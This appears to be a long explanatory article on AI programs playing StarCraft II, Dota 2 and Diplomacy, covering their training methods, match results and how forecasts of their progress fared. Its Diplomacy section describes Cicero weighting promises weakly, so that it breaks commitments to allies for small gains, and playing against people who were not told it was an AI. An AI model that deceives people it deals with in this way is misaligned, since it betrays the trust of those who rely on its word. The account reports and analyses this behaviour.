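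Players on Blizzard's forum made this objection at the time. In the thread *AlphaStar paper is out*, one argued that the ratings had peaked and would fall quickly once people knew what they were facing. Another wanted thousands of games, so that opponents could adapt. The thread also describes a game in which the professional Reynor built a bunker near AlphaStar's base as an early attack, and the program had no sensible response. The commenters are anonymous, some are plainly hostile to the project, and one bad game proves little. But their comments are consistent with MaNa's win in the live game in January, and with his remark to DeepMind after the trial that he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

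AlphaStar was also at a disadvantage, since it did not know its opponents' identities and did not learn from the games. The trial is therefore a fair measure of how it did against strangers. The strict criterion is harder to meet, because a player who is reliably the best has to keep winning after rivals have prepared.

### Superhuman or far from champion level

DeepMind considered its benchmark met and said it had completed the StarCraft II challenge. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that he had not expected AI to be "essentially" superhuman at the game so soon, and "maybe not for another couple of years". Churchill, who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*, called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program so far but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". He thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen.

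These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. AlphaStar reached DeepMind's benchmark, which was Grandmaster level under limits that a professional had approved. Dodge's remark is reasonable if "superhuman" means better than almost everyone. Churchill was comparing AlphaStar with the champion, which is the relevant comparison for the strict criterion. The ratings support him, as does Vinyals's estimate at a press briefing, reported by Kahn, that 50 to 100 players in the world could still beat AlphaStar. Very few players were still ahead of AlphaStar, but they were ahead by a wide margin.

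Korzekwa (2020) estimated for AI Impacts how long programs took to cross the range of human ability at StarCraft. His table has them going from beginner to superhuman between 1998 and 2018. In the text above it, however, he concludes only that AlphaStar was at "a broadly high professional level" in 2018, and warns that the comparison depends on how fast the program may give commands. The text is right, since AI did not pass the best StarCraft players in 2018, the year of the MaNa match.

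### Forecasts of beating the best

Most predicted dates for an AI's first win over a StarCraft II professional were too late, but those for beating the very best players were too early.

When Blizzard announced the trial in July 2019, Irpan expected AlphaStar to beat everyone in blind games. In November he called that prediction "rather decidedly wrong". He had taken the announcement as a sign that the program was already unbeatable, because DeepMind usually announced things only when it was very confident. He later concluded that DeepMind had been confident only that the test was worth running, and that it may have disclosed the trial partly for legal reasons.

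His other forecast, from February 2019, was that AlphaStar could beat any professional in a best-of-five series within a year. By November he had lowered the chance from about 55% to about 45%, assuming DeepMind kept working on the program. It apparently did not. Silver said after the *Nature* paper that the lab "may rest at this point", and no such series took place.

Zhou Hang, a former StarCraft II champion who had become a researcher at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, was more cautious. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2020 he said that programs were still mimicking humans and would need about three years to beat the world's best players, according to Sixth Tone's *The Next Frontier for Mind-Blowing AI*. That points to July 2023. (The article credits AlphaStar with a 99.8% win rate against humans, but 99.8% is the share of players it outranked.)

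In November 2019, Metaculus opened a similar question on when an AI would defeat a top-10 player. It resolved as later than 30 November 2023. AlphaStar had played informal games against Serral, the 2018 world champion, but Metaculus did not count them as meeting the question's terms. An informal game can show that a program is a dangerous opponent without showing that it is better than a champion who has prepared and has something at stake.

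| Forecast | Made in | Target | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan | July 2019 | Beat everyone in blind games | summer 2019 | Wrong: AlphaStar lost 29 of its last 90 games |
| Irpan, about 55% | February 2019 | Be able to beat any professional in a best-of-five | February 2020 | No such series |
| Zhou Hang | July 2020 | Beat the world's best players | about July 2023 | No known win in a formal match |

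These misses are weaker evidence of poor judgement than they seem. Zhou and Irpan were forecasting what programs would be able to do, but the leading project ended soon after they made their forecasts, or even before. Another year of training might have been enough, or AlphaStar might have stalled once professionals began to prepare for it. Nobody tested this, so it is unclear whether the forecasts failed because the problem was hard or because the project ended.

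### StarCraft programs since AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind made it easier for others to continue their work by releasing their replays, pseudocode and a description of the network, though not the trained program. Open-source successors followed, including DI-star, from a group linked to SenseTime. None appears to have a published series win over the world's best players while playing under human-like limits on sight and speed.

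The computing power required is part of the reason. AlphaStar's final training run used 384 of Google's specialised chips for 44 days, or about 16,900 chip-days. Silver told Rock Paper Shotgun that a university could probably match the results if it used its resources well. That may be true of one run, but a project also involves many failed runs. A lab that repeated the work would also mostly be confirming what DeepMind had already shown.

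More recent work has largely moved to general-purpose language models, with much less evidence of their skill than there is for AlphaStar. The GPT-6 agent in *JEV-Star*, for example, has no record against professionals. An agent that plays from the screen has a harder task, because it must identify units and judge their positions and damage from the image while the game keeps moving. No such agent appears to have a public record against top StarCraft players.

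The closest proposal for a contest under human-like conditions is a League of Legends match proposed by Elon Musk's company xAI, with limits on what its model could see and how fast it could act. League of Legends is a team game similar to Dota 2. A win would be good evidence that a program can play a fast game from the screen at the highest level, but it would not settle a forecast about StarCraft.

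### The survey milestone in December 2026

No program had publicly met the 2016 survey's StarCraft milestone by December 2026. AlphaStar fell short on both conditions because it received lists of units instead of video of the screen, and its ratings imply that it would have won fewer than half its games against the top players. Among the survey's fixed-probability respondents, the median date for a 90% chance of reaching the milestone was mid-2026.

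The survey asked only whether the task is *feasible*, and a top lab could probably do it by now with a year of serious work. AlphaStar climbed from the top 0.5% to the top 0.15% in its last 17 days of training, and a large lab could easily use several times as much hardware today. Software that reads the screen has also improved greatly since 2019. A lab could drop AlphaStar's speed limit too, since the milestone does not require it, but the speed experiments suggest that this might not help much by itself.

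No AI has publicly met the milestone. The task has probably become feasible, but nobody can now establish when. The survey's medians of 2021 or 2022 are plausible if AlphaStar needed only more training and a network to read the screen, but the date may be later if professionals could have kept finding weaknesses like the one MaNa used.

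## Dota 2: OpenAI Five and the restricted game

The clearest forecast about AI and Dota 2 overestimated OpenAI Five, OpenAI's team of five bots. In 2018, 48 people answered the Metaculus question *Will OpenAI Five win the majority of its DotA 2 matches*, which was about The International, the game's world championship. The community prediction was 89%, with the middle half of the forecasts between 75% and 95%, but OpenAI Five lost both its matches.

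### Why the crowd was so confident

OpenAI had been more guarded. When it announced the system on 25 June, OpenAI (2018) wrote that it aimed to beat a team of top professionals at The International in August with only a limited set of heroes, the characters that players control, but added, "We may not succeed." Two days later, Irpan (2018) put the chance of success at about 50%. He saw no sign that the bots had stopped improving, but he expected programming work to slow progress because OpenAI still had to add missing parts of the game and fix any bugs that appeared.

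After the losses, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, said that the lab had estimated a 30–40% chance of winning, according to The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*. Before the first match, he had said that an internal poll put the chance below 50%, according to a report in The Verge quoted by gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI.

The Metaculus forecast has a Brier score of 0.79, Irpan's has 0.25 and OpenAI's has between 0.09 and 0.16, where lower is better. We can't judge who forecasts well from one event, since an 89% forecast should fail about one time in nine. But OpenAI had better information, and the crowd had probably put too much weight on one recent match.

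That match took place in San Francisco on 5 August. OpenAI Five won 2–1 against five players from the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally. It won the first two games in under 25 minutes each, whereas an even game takes about 45 (OpenAI, 2018). PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018) mentions that this result led some people to predict that OpenAI Five would win at The International.

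The result was a poor guide to how the bots would do at The International. In the first two games they had picked their own heroes, and before the first one began, the system estimated its chance of winning at 95%, although the line-ups looked about even to human observers. In the third game the audience picked deliberately bad heroes for the bots. The system estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%, and it lost. At The International a third party would supply the line-ups, so the bots could not gain an advantage before play started, and their opponents would be better.

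OpenAI also knew, as the crowd presumably did not, that the system had lost two out of three games to the professional team Team Secret in private on 9 August. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full account of the project, includes the result in a list of matches.

No expert survey covered Dota 2. These forecasts were about one event, played under whatever rules OpenAI could support by then, and none gave a date for AI beating the best players at the full game.

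### Five copies of one network

Each of the five bots ran a copy of the same neural network, which had about 159 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The network was recurrent, meaning it carried a memory from one moment to the next, which was necessary because enemies often disappear from view. Each copy had its own memory and an extra input identifying the hero it controlled.

The network made a decision 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. Each time, it received about 16,000 values, such as the health and position of every visible unit, and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero.

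OpenAI Five learned through self-play, starting from random behaviour. Unlike AlphaStar, which began by imitating people, it used no recordings of human games, though OpenAI did vary its training using statistics on which items people buy. It played 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones, so that it could still beat strategies it had abandoned.

**How the network changed after each batch of play.** OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes successful actions more likely but limits how much any one batch of experience can change the network. Besides choosing actions, the network predicts how much reward it will collect from the current position. If an action leads to more reward than predicted, the difference, called the advantage *A*, is positive. PPO then looks at the ratio *r* between the action's new probability and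 its old one, and adjusts the network to increase

*min[r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A]*

where "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any above 1.2 with 1.2.

Suppose the network attacked a tower in a situation where it does so 10% of the time, and the advantage was +2. Raising the probability to 12% makes the expression 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. Raising it to 30% would give 6 without the clip but still gives 2.4 with it, so the algorithm gains nothing by going past 12%. If the advantage had been −2, it would gain nothing by going below 8%. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that without such a constraint the updates would be far too large. One good result may be luck, and a drastic change could ruin skills the network already has. OpenAI Five averaged each update over one to three million moments of play.

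OpenAI used a technique called reward shaping, which rewarded the network for things that people generally consider good as well as for winning. With a reward only for winning, the network would have had to learn which of 20,000 decisions had mattered. A win earned 5 points, destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned 6, destroying a tower earned between 2.25 and 4.5, and each unit of gold earned 0.006. Dying carried a penalty of 1 point. The system then subtracted the other team's average reward, so the two teams could not both gain by leaving each other alone.

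A barracks initially earned 6 points and a win 5, but every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40% for each ten minutes of play. After half an hour, a barracks was worth 6 × 0.6³ ≈ 1.3 points and a win still 5. The shaping saved a lot of training time but was not essential. In a small experiment, a version that learned only from wins and losses also came to beat OpenAI's hand-written bot consistently, though it took much longer to learn.

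**From individual to team reward.** A setting called team spirit, written *τ*, controlled how far the heroes shared their rewards:

*hero's final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average*

If one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, the team average is 0.2. With *τ* at 0.3, the hero who earned the point receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. With *τ* at 1, all five receive 0.2. Berner and colleagues raised *τ* from 0.3 to 1 during training. Early on, sharing every reward makes it hard for a hero to learn whether its own actions helped. Later, sharing trains it to make sacrifices, such as giving up its own gold to save a stronger teammate.

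Valve, the game's publisher, often changes Dota 2, and OpenAI kept adding parts of the game that it had left out. Retraining from scratch each time would have taken months, so OpenAI used what it called surgery, which alters the network without initially changing how it plays. When the team added an input, such as a timer for the return of a monster, the weights on the new connections started at zero, so the network ignored the timer until training changed them. In late August 2018, days after The International, OpenAI used a rougher form of surgery to more than triple the number of parameters.

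The training run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 and included more than twenty such operations. According to OpenAI (2019), OpenAI Five had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota by the time it faced the world champions in April 2019, up from 10,000 at The International. At its peak, the project used 1,536 graphics processors for learning alone. Berner and colleagues put the computation for learning at 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second for a day. The total is about 7 × 10²² floating-point operations, excluding the computation used to run the games.

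OpenAI had expected to need new algorithms for planning over long periods, but a scaled-up version of PPO was enough. In June, many commenters thought it would take another year for the restricted game to include wards, which reveal parts of the map, and Roshan, a powerful monster that both teams fight over. OpenAI announced both within weeks.

### From one-on-one to the world champions

OpenAI's first public success in Dota 2 was in a much smaller, one-on-one version of the game. In August 2017 its bot played the Ukrainian professional Dendi at The International in Seattle. Synced (2018) reported that the bot won the first game in under ten minutes and that Dendi gave up soon after the second began. According to PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, fans were impressed but did not consider one-on-one play "real" Dota, because teamwork and the choice of heroes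 hardly matter with one player on each side.

OpenAI's five-player system, OpenAI Five, began beating amateurs in spring 2018 under heavy restrictions. Both sides used the same five heroes, and wards, Roshan and invisibility were banned. The system won two of its first three games against an amateur team and two of its first three against a semi-professional team. OpenAI had expected it to lose soundly to both.

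These are its main matches from August 2018 onwards:

| Date | Opponent | Result | How the teams got their heroes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Former professionals and commentators | Won 2–1 | Drafted; audience chose the bots' heroes in game three |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (private) | Lost 1–2 | Drafted |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, at The International | Lost | Set by a third party |
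| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players, at The International | Lost | Set by a third party |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | Won 3–0 | Two set line-ups, one drafted |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports (private) | Won 4–0 | One set, one drafted, two with identical teams |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance (private) | Won 3–0 | Drafted |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | Won 2–0 | Drafted |

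The games at The International were fairly close. OpenAI reported in *The International 2018* (2018) that the bots had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game before they fell behind. This fits the list, in which all five of the system's losses that month lasted more than 35 minutes and all its wins took less than 25. Berner and colleagues say the early versions put large group fights ahead of gathering resources, so they either won quickly or could not recover.

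This had changed by October, since two of the wins over Team Lithium took more than 48 minutes. OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to longer training. After The International, gwern gave "decent odds" that the system would win there the next year, though he wondered whether more training would remove its blind spots or only move them. OpenAI Five beat the champions within eight months, but OpenAI retired it before the next International.

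OG lost the first game in 38 minutes and the second in 21. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* partly attributes the first loss to untested tactics but describes the second as one-sided from the start. If the teams were equally good, OpenAI Five would still win 2–0 a quarter of the time, so the match alone is weak evidence that it was better. Including ten private games, however, OpenAI Five had won twelve in a row against four professional teams. It had not drafted its heroes in five of those private games, so good drafting can't explain the whole streak.

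It is less clear that OpenAI Five could beat every team. Irpan (2019) pointed out that one ranking placed OG only 11th in the world at the time. He didn't think this mattered, because a system that could beat several professional teams would probably overtake the rest with more training. That is plausible, but the list contains no rematch with Team Secret, which he named as one of the further tests.

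OG's Johan Sundstein, known as N0tail, also thought that practice would help the humans. In an interview that Irpan quotes, he was sure that OG would win at least one game out of five and believed that over 50 games it would start winning "very very reliably". Having lost, he had a motive to say this, but OpenAI's next experiment gave his claim some support.

### Three days against the public

From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play against OpenAI Five online. OpenAI wanted to know whether people could find a reliable way to beat it, as they had with the one-on-one bot. Irpan fully expected somebody to succeed, because so many people would try.

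The bots played 3,193 teams in 7,257 competitive games and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. That figure includes 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, some right after the choice of heroes. Leaving all of those out gives 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%. (GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* combines the smaller number of wins with the higher percentage.)

The first human victory came after 459 games. ONE Esports credits it to Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, and mentions allegations of cheating. In all, 29 teams won at least once. Most opponents were far below professional level, so the overall win rate is weak evidence of how the system would do against the best teams.

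The repeat winners are more informative. One team won ten games in a row, almost a quarter of all human victories. According to ONE Esports, it avoided the group fights that the bots were good at and instead attacked along separate paths, a tactic called split-pushing. Its players also intercepted the bots' computer-controlled troops before they reached the base, because buildings are much harder to damage without such troops nearby. They used invisibility to escape ambushes, bought items effective against buildings, and destroyed the main building, the Ancient, before the bots came back to defend it.

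A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in 1,024 attempts. Since only 29 teams won a game at all, this team was almost certainly the favourite by the end. ONE Esports reported that players had also been discussing on Reddit and Discord how to exploit the bots.

Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written bots. The small number of winning teams supports his claim, but a good team can also use a weakness that is difficult to exploit. OpenAI Five had no equivalent of AlphaStar's exploiters, which may be why it was never penalized in training for leaving its base exposed.

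### How much the restrictions mattered

OpenAI relaxed the rules considerably in ten months:

| | June 2018 | 5 August 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes | The same five on both sides | 18 | 17 of 117 |
| Wards, Roshan, invisibility | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Items and runes that give control of extra units | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Couriers per team | Five | Five, invulnerable | One, which can die |
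| Input | Game data | Game data | Game data |
| Reaction time | 80 milliseconds | 200 milliseconds | 217 milliseconds on average |

The small pool of heroes is the most serious restriction. Each hero has its own abilities, and much of the skill in Dota is knowing how they combine. With 17 heroes, there are about 4.9 million ways to fill two teams of five, and OpenAI Five could estimate its chance of winning for each of them in advance. With all 117 heroes, there would be more than 10¹⁶ ways. After OG's first pick in the first game, OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 53% to 65%.

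The restriction applied to both sides but affected the professionals more, because they had built their careers on a different version of the game, and the bots had trained only on this one. In a remark that gwern quotes, Brockman acknowledged that professionals did not know which strategies worked best with so few heroes.

Berner and colleagues compared training runs with different numbers of heroes and found that early training was only about 20% slower with 80 heroes than with 17. They suggest that an agent with 80 heroes could reach a similar level with roughly 20% more training. However, to keep the comparison fair, all the test games used the same five heroes. The experiment therefore shows that practising with many other heroes only slightly slows learning with those five, but it doesn't show that the network learned to play the other 75 well.

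OpenAI had less success when it tried this in practice. After The International, it trained OpenAI Five for several weeks with up to 25 heroes. The system's play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of players and was still improving, but too slowly to get to professional level by April. OpenAI thought the problem was solvable but had not had time to find its cause. For the final, it went back to the old pool, minus one hero whose abilities Valve had changed.

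The banned items matter less, because by April 2019 only a few were still banned, such as Manta Style and Helm of the Dominator, which let a player control several units at once. OpenAI left them out to avoid extra programming. This removed some strategies from the game, but OpenAI had by then allowed other items it once banned, including Bottle and Divine Rapier.

Couriers carry items from the shop to the heroes. A normal team then had one, which the enemy could kill, but until mid-August 2018 each hero in OpenAI's games had its own, and nothing could harm it. This gave the bots a steady supply of healing items, so they could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI switched to a single courier only days before The International. It did not think the switch caused the bots' losses there, and Team Secret's two wins under the old rule in the earlier private match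 support that view. All the bots' later wins came with one courier, so the objection that the extra couriers gave them an unfair advantage applies only to the early results.

Like the first AlphaStar, OpenAI Five read data from the game instead of looking at the screen, and each bot received, all at once, everything its team could see. Berner and colleagues doubt that this gave the bots a significant advantage. That seems to understate the advantage in a team game, since five players who always know one another's exact health and position will coordinate better than five who have to ask. Irpan thought the bots could see far more at once than any human but did not object.

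Reaction time is a smaller concern. In June 2018 the bots responded in 80 milliseconds, much faster than a person. OpenAI then slowed them to 200 milliseconds and saw no change in how they played. In the final version the delay varied between 167 and 267 milliseconds. People take about 250 milliseconds to respond to a simple visual signal in a laboratory, and probably longer in a busy game, so the bots were still a little faster and more consistent. Irpan watched the OG match and thought they looked like a player with very good control rather than a superhuman one.

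Some of OpenAI's shortcuts made the bots weaker. Hand-written rules, not the network, decided which items the bots bought, which abilities they improved first and where the courier went. Brockman called these scripted parts a clear weakness that more training would not fix.

OpenAI's best defence against the charge that the match was unfair is that OG agreed to the rules. The champions knew which heroes and items were available, could choose from the same pool and tried to exploit the bots' habits. OpenAI had also described the extra couriers as the last major difference from what most professionals considered real Dota. However, the match was limited to 17 heroes, so it was not a test of the full game.

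### Which criterion OpenAI Five met

OpenAI Five met the loose criterion on 5 August 2018, when it beat the team of former professionals. If the one-on-one game counts, OpenAI's earlier bot met it in August 2017. If the opponents must be a team of active professionals, the date is 5 October 2018, when OpenAI Five played a private series against Team Lithium.

OpenAI Five did not meet the strict criterion, since its limited hero pool alone rules it out. Berner and colleagues call its performance superhuman, which is debatable even for the restricted game. Its twelve straight wins over professional teams are strong evidence, but one team beat it ten times in a row online by repeatedly exploiting a weakness.

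OpenAI soon had a stronger version. To check how well surgery had worked, it trained a new network from scratch on the final rules. After two months and about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five, the new network beat the final version of OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. It might have been superhuman at the restricted game, but beating OpenAI Five does not show that it lacked the same blind spots. Berner and colleagues report no matches between the new network and professionals.

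As of December 2026, no program is known to have beaten a top Dota 2 team with all the heroes available. Gwern's reading list on OpenAI Five includes later research on similar games, such as Ye and colleagues' *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), but no later system for Dota 2.

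## Diplomacy: Cicero and the dispute over expert and superhuman play

Between August and October 2022, a program called Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an online league and scored about twice as much as its average human opponent. Meta had built it to negotiate in ordinary English, and nobody told the other players they were facing a program. The best-known forecast had put expert-level play in 2025. Three years after Cicero, Metaculus users were still waiting for superhuman play.

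### Seven powers and no binding promises

The players run Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a map of 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. Each centre supports one army or fleet, so a player who captures centres can build more units. Anyone who controls 18 centres wins outright.

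The game starts in 1901, and each year has a spring and a fall turn. Players first talk in private, two at a time. Then they all submit secret orders, which take effect simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and fleets can also carry armies across water. There are no dice and all units are equally strong, so one unit cannot push out another without support. For example, a French army in Belgium cannot push a German army out of Holland alone, but it can if an English fleet in the North Sea supports the attack and nobody supports the German army.

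This is why players need one another and why they talk. But England doesn't have to order the support it promised France, and France finds out only when everyone reveals their orders.

Outright wins are uncommon. Most games end by agreement or at a fixed date, and the players then divide the points. Cicero's games stopped at the end of 1908 and used this rule:

*score = (own centres)² / (sum of every player's centres squared)*

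If the final centre counts are 10, 8, 7, 5, 4, 0 and 0, the leader scores 100/254, or 39%, while holding 29% of the centres. The seven scores add up to 100%, so the average is always about 14.3%.

Researchers also study a version without messages, called "no-press" or "gunboat" Diplomacy. Players can still support each other's units, but they have to guess what the others intend. A program for this version does not need to understand or write language, so success at it is weak evidence that a program could negotiate in the full game.

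### A 2025 forecast and a receding median

In August 2021 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story in which AI reaches expert level at Diplomacy in 2025. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the story was his best guess at a plausible course of events, and that he was not confident in every detail. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, counts Diplomacy among the story's few misses because AI first beat humans at the game in late 2022. If Cicero played at expert level, Kokotajlo's date was two to three years too late.

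Kokotajlo was also wrong about how it would happen. He had imagined that labs would train large language models on many games, including Diplomacy, and that this would produce capable AI agents. Meta instead built a specialised system just for Diplomacy. Kokotajlo called this part of his forecast "totally wrong". He also thinks Cicero was "kind of cheating" because, as he recalls, it matched humans only when they didn't know they were playing an AI.

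How much forecasters should learn from Cicero's early arrival depends on why it came early. Gwern had argued that people who expected bigger neural networks to keep improving had foreseen the result, while researchers working on the game had not. The AI critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis pointed instead to Cicero's many hand-designed parts. In *On the Diplomacy AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and plays Diplomacy, leaned towards Marcus and Davis's view. He also agreed with gwern that the main news was that Meta had bothered to build such a program. If so, the 2025 date was too late partly because Kokotajlo could not know which game a large lab would pick next.

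Metaculus' *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman* (2022) covers the harder target, superhuman play. It opened on 13 July 2022, about four months before Meta announced Cicero, and was still open in late 2025. The latest median below appeared in a list beside an older question about Go, Adrian's *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015).

| Date of the forecast | Median | Middle half of the probability | Wait until the median |
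|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 20 November 2025 | December 2024 to April 2027 | 11 months |
| August 2025 | 26 November 2026 | September 2025 to September 2028 | 15 months |
| About November 2025 | 11 July 2027 | May 2026 to July 2029 | 20 months |

The median moved back by almost 20 months in less than a year, so the expected wait grew. By December 2026 the first two predicted dates had passed, and no published match appeared to show superhuman play. This may be due to a lack of testing rather than unexpected difficulty. The question is when AI will be *revealed* to be superhuman, which requires a convincing test, and few people seem to be working on one. Interest in the question is also low, as the number of forecasters rose only from 95 to 101 between the first and last forecasts.

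### Diplodocus and the game without messages

Self-play works less well in Diplomacy than in two-player games. With more than two players, as in six-player poker, an equilibrium strategy does not protect a player from losing on average. Diplomacy also rewards cooperation, and people cooperate by following conventions, which a program may not learn by playing only against copies of itself. A program that learned to drive this way, for example, might settle on the left side of the road, which would fail in France, where people drive on the right.

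Meta's researchers ran into this problem even in games without messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the *Science* paper on Cicero, reports that one self-play program was superhuman at two-player versions of the game but did badly in games with several humans. It had learned to behave in ways that potential allies did not expect.

Their solution was to keep self-play close to human behaviour. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used this method to train an agent called Diplodocus. In a 200-game tournament without messages, with 62 people ranging from beginners to experts, two versions of Diplodocus each had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games. They came first and third in a rating model that accounts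 for the opposition.

That is a strong result, though a person was rated between them and the tournament was not against the world's leading players. It also came quickly, since according to Mowshowitz, gwern had noted as recently as June 2020 that the best neural networks could not beat humans even at the simplified game. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)* mentions that an earlier Meta program, SearchBot, had already ranked in the top 2% of players on webDiplomacy in this version. By the autumn of 2022, then, the main skill AI still lacked in Diplomacy was negotiation.

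### How Cicero chooses its moves

Cicero has a planner that decides what to do and a language model that turns the plan into messages. Meta trained it on 125,261 games from webDiplomacy, of which 40,408 included conversations, with about 12.9 million messages in all.

Cicero starts by predicting what every player will do. A network trained to imitate people takes the board and the conversation so far as input, and outputs a probability for each set of orders a player might submit. If England has just agreed to retreat, the probability of a retreat goes up. But imitation alone is unreliable, because the network can learn accidental links between words and moves, and because players lie.

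The planner therefore adjusts the prediction, using an algorithm called piKL. It assumes that each player wants a good result but does not stray far from what people usually do in that situation. Player *i* is taken to maximise

*Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × D(πᵢ‖τᵢ)*

Here *πᵢ* is the player's strategy, meaning the probability of each possible set of orders, and *π₋ᵢ* is the other six players' strategies. The first term, *uᵢ*, is the player's expected reward. The anchor *τᵢ* is the imitation network's prediction, and *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the strategy departs from it, with zero meaning the two are identical. The number *λ* sets the size of the penalty for departing from normal human behaviour.

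For fixed behaviour by the other players, the solution is simple:

*probability of action a is proportional to τᵢ(a) × exp(value of a / λ)*

Suppose that after England's promise the imitation network assigns 80% probability to a retreat and 20% to an attack, but an attack would be worth 0.05 more to England. If *λ* is 0.5, the predicted chance of an attack rises only to 22%. It rises to 40% if *λ* is 0.05, and to 97% if *λ* is 0.01. Lowering *λ* therefore makes Cicero's predictions depend less on what players say and more on what would benefit them. Since each player's best choice depends on what the others do, the algorithm recalculates everyone's strategy many times and averages the results.

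Cicero gives a promise less weight when breaking it would benefit the player who made it, and has no separate lie detector for use during play. In an example from Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, Cicero plays France, is fighting England and proposes a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an English retreat with 85% probability and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability, so it keeps its armies on the coast to defend and sends its fleet to attack Edinburgh. If England agrees but also asks France to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

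Conversations are private, so Cicero must also keep track of who knows what. If it is planning an attack with an ally, it should not assume that the victim knows about the plan. It predicts each player's orders from its own conversation with that player, then adjusts those predictions because the others can coordinate in conversations it never sees.

Finally, Cicero picks the orders that do best against these predictions, with a small preference for orders that fit what it has said:

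*value of the orders + 0.003 × log(probability that a person would give them after this conversation)*

The preference is weak. Suppose Cicero has promised to support an ally, and the imitation network gives betrayal a probability 100 times lower than support. The penalty for betrayal is then 0.003 × log(100), or about 0.014. If values measure shares of the final score, Cicero will break its promise for an expected gain of about 1.4 percentage points. It uses a larger *λ* when predicting other players, so it expects them to follow the conversation more faithfully than it does itself.

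The planner requires an estimate of how good each position is. Cicero learned to make these estimates through self-play, again keeping its play close to human behaviour. Simulating conversations in all those games would have taken too much computation, so Meta relied on human moves already reflecting the effects of conversation. For example, two allies attack the same region on the same turn because they agreed to.

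### From a plan to a message

One input to Cicero's 2.7-billion-parameter language model is what Meta calls an intent, which consists of the orders Cicero plans to give and the orders it would like the other player to give. Without intents, a model trained only to imitate Diplomacy players would write plausible messages with no purpose. To choose the other player's orders, the planner considers only those that are reasonably likely, either because they would benefit that player or because of what the two have discussed, and picks the ones that are best for Cicero. If the intent is for Italy to enter Bulgaria with Austrian help, the model might write a message asking Austria for support into Bulgaria.

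To train the model this way, Meta needed to know the intent behind millions of old messages. The orders players later submitted were a poor guide, since people lie or change their minds. For each message, another network therefore estimated what the two players would have done if the conversation had ended there and both had been honest. On a small test set, the estimated intents matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

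Experts rated messages written for 126 situations. When the language model was given intents, 93% of its messages fitted the plan and 37% were notably better than an average human's. The figures were 76% and 21% for a language model that saw neither intents nor the board. Cicero updates its plan each time it sends or receives a message, so it can make an honest proposal and break it a minute later without having planned to lie.

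Several filters check each message before Cicero sends it. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, and together they caught 83% of it in a test. Another filter removes messages that contradict Cicero's intent. A third estimates how the message would change the other players' behaviour and blocks it if Cicero would be worse off, for example because the message reveals an attack. Experts preferred the messages this last filter accepted to those it rejected only 62% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

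### Forty games in an online league

Cicero played in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy from 19 August to 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and a game took less than two hours. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report that Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents.

"More than double" slightly overstates Cicero's advantage, because every point it won came out of its opponents' scores. Cicero scored 1.8 times the 14.3% that an average player would get in its seat. Luck is an unlikely explanation. Even if Cicero had won everything or nothing in each game, which is the noisiest possible case, the standard error over 40 games would be 6.9 percentage points, and its score would be 1.7 standard errors above average. Outright wins are uncommon, so the true uncertainty must be a good deal smaller.

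Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played five or more. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, but that is weaker evidence. The ranking used each player's best three games out of a maximum of six, so someone who played six could discard their three worst results, and only six participants played five or more.

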